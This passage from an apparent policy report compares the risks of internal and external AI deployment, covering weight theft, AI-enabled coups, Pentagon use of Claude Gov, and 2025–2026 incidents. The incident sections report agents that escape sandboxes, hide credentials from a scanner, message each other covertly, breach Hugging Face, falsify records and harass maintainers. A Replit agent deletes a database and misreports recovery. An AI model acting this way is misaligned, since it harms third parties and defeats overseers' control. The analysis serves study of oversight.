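Release can also shorten that delay by allowing distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more powerful one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies allege that Moonshot drew "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, as Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale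 campaigns* reports. If so, some of Fable's capabilities passed through its public interface into a model that anyone can download. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model because they never see its answers.

Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the filters on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. In a July 2026 letter, over 70 companies made a broader version of this argument and urged policymakers not to ban open weights.

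### Insiders and AI-enabled coups

An employee could use an internal model for the same crimes as a customer, possibly with a version that refuses nothing. The larger concern is that people at the top of a company or government could use AI to take power illegitimately. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. They think the most likely leaders of such a coup are the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

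The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. If a plot needed the help of 100 people, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, it would stay secret only 0.6 per cent of the time. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, it would stay secret about 60 per cent of the time. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much protection a society could lose without any change in its laws.

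*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its own report, lists three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. These AI systems would carry out orders that human staff might refuse, and the leaders could build them openly because obedience to leaders is normal.

Secret loyalties are harder to detect. Someone might train a model to serve its users in every normal situation but advance another person's interests whenever an opportunity arose. Customers and governments could then install the model themselves. The harm would occur in external deployment, but it would have originated internally if the plotter had used an AI system inside the company to plant the loyalty.

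The third factor is exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues describe how a few officials might use capabilities that nobody else could match to increase their power until they could stage a coup. One project might pull far ahead of its rivals, or a few people within the leading project might control its best systems.

Stix and colleagues describe how exclusive access could arise without a plot. If AI automates AI research, the leading company can use its lead to move further ahead. It may then release less, to deny competitors any benefit from its models. If its models improved very rapidly, the company could gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing in time, and democratic institutions might weaken gradually or all at once. Keeping models internal adds to the danger in this scenario, even though the risk of customer misuse is a reason to do so.

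The case for worrying about coups rests mostly on reasoning about future systems, and it faces several objections. One is that an AI can't occupy a capital just by planning well. Unless machines do much of the work of armies and police, the plotters will need people with guns, some of whom may refuse. The danger to a country therefore depends partly on military use of AI and partly on what happens inside a developer.

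A secret loyalty would also be difficult to create, because the plotter would have to give a model an aim that survived later training and stayed hidden in tests. Agent-4 faced a similar problem with its successor. However, an insider with authority over training would have much control over what the model learned, and might also be able to weaken the tests.

Another objection is that the plotters might lose control of the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and accidentally cause an AI takeover.

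Ordinary security measures may also miss an insider who has permission to use the model. OpenAI lists protection against misuse under external deployment, while its internal safeguards centre on alignment and monitoring. A monitor that checks whether agents exceed their instructions could miss an agent that follows harmful instructions from a senior employee. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse by their own staff and audit models for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their best systems with several outside parties, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent provider.

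### Thieves

Theft can turn an internal model into an external one without any decision by the developer. OpenAI protects Astra through trained refusals, separate filters, and monitoring that can lead to action against an account. Only the refusals are part of the weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters and monitoring, and could train the refusals away as users of open-weight models do. A research version that never refused would not need this retraining. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model, which favours governments and well-funded groups.

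Stealing the weights gives an attacker much more than stealing access to a model or copying its answers.

| What the attacker gets | Safeguards that remain | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's access key | The developer's usual filters and monitoring | Cancel the key |
| Answers for distillation | Only those the copier chooses to build | Block the accounts, but not the new model |
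| The weights | Refusals, until the thief removes them | Very little |

Criminals already steal access keys for AI models. In one case that Anthropic describes, attackers used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The developer could still observe and stop that activity, which it could not do if a thief ran the model on their own machines.

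Developers have strengthened their security as their models have improved. During Astra's development, OpenAI introduced better protection and encryption for weights, isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and more monitoring, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic includes the security of weights among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which makes sense because a thief could run the model without its filters on those subjects. Encryption protects stored copies of the weights, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model, so an attacker who controls that computer may still get them. Companies also have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the measures would stop a determined government.

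### Which actors each setting exposes society to

External deployment exposes society mainly to misuse by customers and to rivals who copy what a model can do, while internal deployment exposes it mainly to misuse by insiders. Thieves are a threat in both settings. Stealing a model frees them from its safeguards, and if the model is unreleased, they also gain capabilities that the public and its defenders may not have.

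The evidence is strongest for misuse by customers, who attack frequently, although none of the attacks described here came close to a catastrophe. The danger from insiders is more speculative and grows with the gap between the models a company has and those everyone else can use. Releasing models narrows that gap but gives more customers the means to do harm. Sharing a model with a limited number of vetted, independent organisations, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would reduce the insiders' advantage while adding far fewer potential attackers than a public release. But each organisation would have its own insiders, and any that held a copy of the weights would give thieves another target.

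## Government and national-security use as a third setting

Government use of a purchased model counts as external deployment, but the conditions can be closer to those of internal deployment. The model may run on classified networks, with restrictions altered for the buyer, and it may inform decisions about the use of force.

Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national-security users, is the best-documented example because Anthropic and the US government have fought over it in court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) uses undisputed facts to describe how it works at the Defense Department.

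| | Inside the developer | Ordinary customer of a hosted model | Claude Gov at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the prompts | The developer | The customer and the developer | The department, but not Anthropic |
| Who can shut the model down | The developer | The developer | The department and its contractors, but not Anthropic |
| What limits its use | Company rules and monitoring | Trained refusals, filters and a usage policy | Training and a looser usage policy |

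Once Anthropic has delivered the model, it has little more control than a developer that has published its model's weights. But only one customer has the model, and that customer can keep secret how it uses the model.

### What the Pentagon uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

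Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. The policy is therefore only a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

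Most military staff use AI through GenAI.mil, which the department launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, which 3 million people can use (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Army units also build agents, one of which cut the time for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*).

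In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. By contrast, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that the department was not using Anthropic's Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account of his CNBC interview.

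### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The department held that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools.

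On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the law behind the designation concerned sabotage by adversaries. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this second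 law as requiring no malicious intent, so it was enough that Claude might refuse to work during an operation.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

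The courts also emphasised different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or disable a model it had delivered, while the appeals court worried about restrictions that Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. The two points are compatible, and together they suggest that a contract alone offers little protection. If officials secretly broke its terms, Anthropic would probably never find out. A refusal trained into the model might stop them, but the Pentagon objects to such restrictions.

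### Distorted advice to officials

Anthropic includes sabotage of government decisions among its eight pathways to catastrophe, but a model can distort advice without any hidden aim. A model that summarises a hundred reports leaves out most of their content, and one that drafts options for a minister affects which ones the minister considers.

Pentagon staff have already used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). In October 2026 the department ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying documents. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's authoritative reference for original classification decisions, so a consistent error in it could affect what Congress and the public can learn.

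Slanted advice is hard to detect because many policy questions have no agreed answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how models' recommendations varied instead of marking them right or wrong. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers changed the country and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times.

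In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. The five answers to a prompt all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official would have to ask more than once to see this inconsistency, and even repeating the question would not reveal a slant that appeared every time.

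### Escalation in military decisions

Jensen and colleagues gave the models five choices in a crisis: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, with the Chinese models ERNIE lowest and GLM highest. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the share of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

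*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found much more escalation in a longer simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the crisis and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

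No model chose to give way or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the violence. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Deadlines also changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models, but it won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline. In some of those, it escalated suddenly. A government that tested it only without deadlines could have badly misjudged it.

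The design of the game may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Payne's models played national leaders in contests with a winner and a loser, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. Payne also replaced some moves at random with more aggressive ones to imitate accidents, and this happened in 86 per cent of the games. Neither study had people play the same scenarios for comparison, but Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a US-China conflict, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

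These results don't show that a model would start a nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more plausible danger is that hurried leaders rely on a model's assessment of the enemy, or choose from a list of options in which a nuclear threat looks normal. Neither study tested whether such advice changes what people decide.

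### A leader's use of AI against the constitution

Company insiders planning a coup would need access to a developer's models. A head of government already commands the army and the intelligence services, and could misuse models that those services had bought openly. Soldiers can refuse to fire on protesters, and analysts can leak an illegal surveillance programme. Autonomous weapons would obey an order to fire unless someone had trained them to refuse it, and AI systems could watch far more people than a human agency could.

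Anthropic's two remaining restrictions covered these uses. The Pentagon's alternative, "all lawful uses", protects people only as far as the law does. Lawmakers may have permitted an agency to hold several sets of records without anticipating what AI can infer by combining them. MeriTalk reports a military example from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. An AI system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment data might work out which units would soon be unready to fight, even if no single document contained that information. The same technique could identify a government's political opponents from records that seem harmless on their own.

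*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side, that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses. A company that could disable an army's systems would hold dangerous power. Legislation could impose the same limits with more democratic authority than a supplier's contract, but the leader's party might control the legislature. There is no public evidence that the US government has used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so concern about this threat rests on a judgement about the future.

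### A state takeover of a developer's models

A government might also take a developer's models instead of buying them. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. He chose the supply chain designation instead. The threat concerned a product the Pentagon already used, but a government could try to obtain unreleased models in a similar way, or take over the whole company.

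If a state took control of the most capable AI models, its officials might also get versions that refuse no requests. The state might protect the weights from foreign spies better than a company could, but it could also end outside assessments such as METR's and keep the models' existence secret. Exclusive access to these models, which Davidson and colleagues fear, would then belong to people who also control the army.

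So far, the US government has had little need to do this. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. That would change if one developer moved far ahead of the others, because the government could no longer get an equivalent model elsewhere.

### What the law leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose rather than the type of organisation, so it also covers private contractors. The act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own national security and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

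The word "exclusively" limits the gap, so the act still covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, or a military system that the police later use for law enforcement. But the government has an incentive to describe domestic surveillance as national security, since that would take it outside the act. Constitutional and human rights law would still apply, though neither imposes the testing and documentation that the act requires for high-risk systems.

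American rules have similar gaps. The White House budget office's 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI do not cover national security systems. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore comply with that law without assessing how the military might lawfully use the developer's model.

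### Whether governments' own safeguards are enough

Governments have protections that many companies lack. The Defense Department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it for operations. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's product also went through months of security testing, although it was only for unclassified work. Military staff also work under a chain of command that makes particular people responsible for decisions.

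Such testing should catch many ordinary errors and security flaws, but it is less likely to find a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase or a change in behaviour that appears only in a real crisis. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This helped Anthropic's case, but it also means that the Pentagon can predict the behaviour of other suppliers' models no better than Claude's.

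Effective human command depends on people having enough time and information. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* claims that Claude helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had split the review over that day, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. This pace shows how little time people may have to question a model's work once a war begins, but it doesn't show that the review was careless, since planners may have approved many of the targets earlier.

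A chain of command also offers no protection when the person at the top is the danger. That protection has to come from courts, legislatures and the press, and Lin's ruling against the president's order shows that courts can provide it. But that dispute reached the courts only because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued. If a supplier agreed to everything, or a government misused a model on a classified network, there might be nobody outside who knew enough to bring a case.

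## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about where failures begin

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents being trained or tested had acted against outside people or systems. The incidents confirm METR's January 2025 argument, made mainly from principle, that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. They are weaker evidence for the argument about corrupted successors, because most of the agents were taking security tests rather than helping to build new models.

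### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed why it had paused staff access to its unreleased long-running model. In one internal evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked entrants to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results to GitHub. OpenAI reports that earlier models had given up at this point.

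In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner would not recognise it. It explained this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

The GitHub post did no obvious damage, but OpenAI could not undo its effects. Six later record-setting entries cited the post, even though the company had closed it quickly. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. A discovery by OpenAI's unreleased model had therefore helped a competitor's model before the public knew about the incident. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

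Transformer also quotes a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Of these incidents, this comes closest to a model trying to influence its successors. A more ordinary explanation is that the notes were a form of memory. OpenAI later found that agents in training often left notes for this purpose, and that other agents then discovered and used them.

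### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of behaviour that began in training two months earlier. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes where they could install programs from an internal software library. Many of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or contact one another. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the library asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and agents began using the library to exchange messages. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the library to reach the internet.

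Staff saw parts of this and did not stop it. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were using the library as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the library. Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and security tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier. The argument about corrupted successors relies on the possibility that staff might see a warning and discount it, which happened here more than once.

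Agents set up a new message board on 8 July while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, took part without its usual filters. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

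Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

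Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face caught the intrusion first, and disclosed on 16 July that it had reported to law enforcement an attack by an unknown AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI started investigating on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, and connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

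### What the attack adds to the argument about internal agents

The agents' goals stayed close to the test but extended beyond each agent's own task. Some agents risked failing their tasks to run experiments that might help the others. One agent coordinated the others and sent out hundreds of assignments. Another recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted its approval. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although some agents refused on ethical grounds. This shows that an agent can pick up a harmful goal from other agents while it works, though it is not evidence of a lasting misaligned aim.

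The attack also makes it harder to rely on agents being bad at concealment. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained small, successful falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, and they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. A monitor that read this reasoning could have caught them, but OpenAI had not run its monitors on these tests.

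OpenAI later replayed the attack with its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new attack would be. A case from September is better evidence because it happened live. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

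Two details show how one model might affect another. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat. Training rewarded this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the finished model more likely to do the same in tests. This is an example of the careless kind of corruption, because it required no planning. Then, on 19 July, a different internal model used keys and code left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control of the library. The earlier agents had helped it without changing its training or sharing any aim with it.

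Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. The company shared over a thousand complete transcripts with them but could redact non-public information from their report. They state that the report discloses any redaction important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of those.

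### The breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three breaches among 141,006 test runs. In September the company disclosed a fourth, from January. In each case Claude was playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which an agent breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The models had their normal safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that protect released versions.

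- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials, gained access to several hundred rows of data and deleted some records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to reach the company's database.
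- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first called the three July cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September, after re-running Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per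 cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The Mythos 5 case also exposes a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the transcript, and they missed the attack because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught it reliably. A model that deceives itself, or does something similar, may therefore get past a safeguard that would catch a model openly planning harm.

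In early August, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during a security test. CTV News reports that Meta blamed its testing partner, Irregular, for mistakenly giving the model internet access. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the victim's internal systems.

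Irregular had also built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, so two competing developers had similar failures in tests run with the same supplier. These resemble the common-cause failures that people fear among customers, but the shared weakness was in the testing that developers rely on to make models safe for customers.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026, covering seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most that the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

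In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

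Some tasks were misconfigured, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But agents sometimes went beyond it even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better tests would probably not eliminate the behaviour.

This case was neither purely internal nor purely external deployment. AISI, a government body, ran the models on its own systems, so the developers could not watch or stop them. But it had access to versions that ordinary customers could not get. Giving outsiders this kind of access is one of the main remedies people propose for secrecy inside AI companies, and this case shows that the outsiders need strong containment too.

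### Failures of released agents

Customers' agents also cause damage, usually to the customer. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. A year earlier, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how an agent with remote access to his computer had made it unusable by altering the system.

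In these failures, as in the internal ones, an agent with too much access went beyond what its user wanted. But these agents did not attack strangers, perhaps because customers seldom ask an agent to break into anything and released models have more safeguards. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Anthropic believes that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three breaches it examined in depth. Both claims come from the developers, and neither covers a customer who turns off the protections or runs an open-weight model.

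When customers' agents have attacked third parties on a large scale, people have usually told them to, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025.

### Where the failures began and where the harm fell

| Incident | Where it began | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model posts to GitHub, by May 2026 | Evaluation inside OpenAI | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Training and evaluation inside OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI |
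| Claude's four breaches, from January 2026 | Evaluation with an outside partner | Several outside organisations |
| Meta's breach, disclosed August 2026 | Evaluation with the same partner | An outside company |
| AISI's live-internet runs, July 2026 | Evaluation at a government institute | No harm found, though agents targeted real people |
| OpenAI's model reaches the internet, September 2026 | Training inside OpenAI | No victim reported |
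| Replit's agent deletes a database, July 2025 | Use by a customer | The customer |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Misuse by a customer | Some of about 30 targeted organisations |

If a risk arises where the failure starts, the incidents in the table support the internal view, at least for harm that nobody intended. Most of the victims, however, were outside. If a risk instead arises where it could have been prevented, the incidents still point mainly to the internal setting, because better sandboxes and monitoring at the developers and their testing partners could have prevented most of the breaches.

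But the table counts tests as internal, and Kwon and Casper's stricter definition would exclude them. Anthropic's and Meta's models were taking security tests, and Anthropic runs such tests before release to decide which safeguards customers' versions need. A company that banned its staff from using AI but still tested models before selling them could have had the same breaches. The Hugging Face case fits the internal view better, because the main model existed only for internal research. Only the GitHub case clearly involved an agent doing AI research, and that agent went against instructions by publishing a useful result. None of the incidents shows an agent deliberately corrupting a successor.

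The tests also made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary work, because developers told the agents to attack something, switched off safeguards and sometimes set unsolvable tasks. An agent that writes training code has less reason to break into another company, but it may have more opportunity to do lasting damage, and that damage would be harder to recognise than a break-in.

### Why the number of known incidents is a poor guide

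The number of published incidents depends heavily on how hard people look. Anthropic found its first three breaches within two days of starting its search, months after the earliest had happened. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The company's first search missed the January breach, which was discovered only while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. No developer has reported a comparable search of what customers' agents do.

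A customer whose agent deletes a database may have good reason not to tell anyone. Suppose that in one year developers' own agents caused 12 serious failures and customers' agents caused 1,000. If the public learned of ten from each group, the published counts would be equal.

Developers also choose much of what to disclose. Probably no state law required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. An attack on another company is hard to keep secret once the victim notices, but a developer can stay silent about an agent that falsified an internal experiment. METR's 44 incidents have a similar limitation. The public record therefore probably overrepresents break-ins relative to less visible failures in research, which matter most to the argument about successors.

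The rates are also hard to compare. Anthropic's first search found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122, or about one in 12. The difference is mostly due to the conditions. AISI gave every agent internet access and used some of the most capable models, while Anthropic's search covered any run in which Claude might have reached the internet. Neither rate indicates how often an agent would misbehave while doing a company's research or a customer's accounts.

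None of these incidents was a catastrophe or came close to causing mass death. The Hugging Face attack is the most worrying for loss of control, because hundreds of agents worked together for days on something no human had asked for, without OpenAI realising it. OpenAI was able to shut the models down once it understood what was happening, but a more capable group of agents might have used those days to make itself harder to stop.

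## How the speed of AI progress decides which setting matters more

One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was already commercially available, so outsiders had some idea of what it could do. They would know far less about an internal model several generations beyond anything public. How likely such a model is depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of AI research.

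If progress is slow, a developer's best model is only a little better than the models available to the public, and customers have years to hand important work to agents, so the dangers of widespread use have time to build up. If progress is fast, a model could become capable of causing a catastrophe while only its developer's staff are using it, and before customers rely on its predecessors.

### How far ahead an internal model gets

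The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. It is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the delay before release. The gap can be measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many test results into one score. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The table assumes that a developer releases each model four months after its staff start using it.

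| Pace of progress | Points gained per year | Internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 15 | 5 points |
| Twice as fast | 30 | 10 points |
| Five times as fast | 75 | 25 points |
| Ten times as fast | 150 | 50 points |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 29 months earlier. At ten times the recent pace, a developer's staff would be using a model about twice that far ahead of anything the public had seen.

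This is an illustration, not a forecast. Part of the recent growth comes from adding computing power, which would not necessarily speed up if AI did the research. A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of danger. A five-point difference might matter little in practice at one level, but at another it might separate a model that needs help with a cyberattack from one that doesn't.

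The delay before release can also change. If progress ran ten times as fast, the developer could keep the gap at five points only by releasing each model within 12 days, which would leave little time for safety tests. It might instead hold models back for longer, as Stix and colleagues expect a leading company to do if its models give it an advantage over rivals. Faster progress and the longer delay would then both widen the gap.

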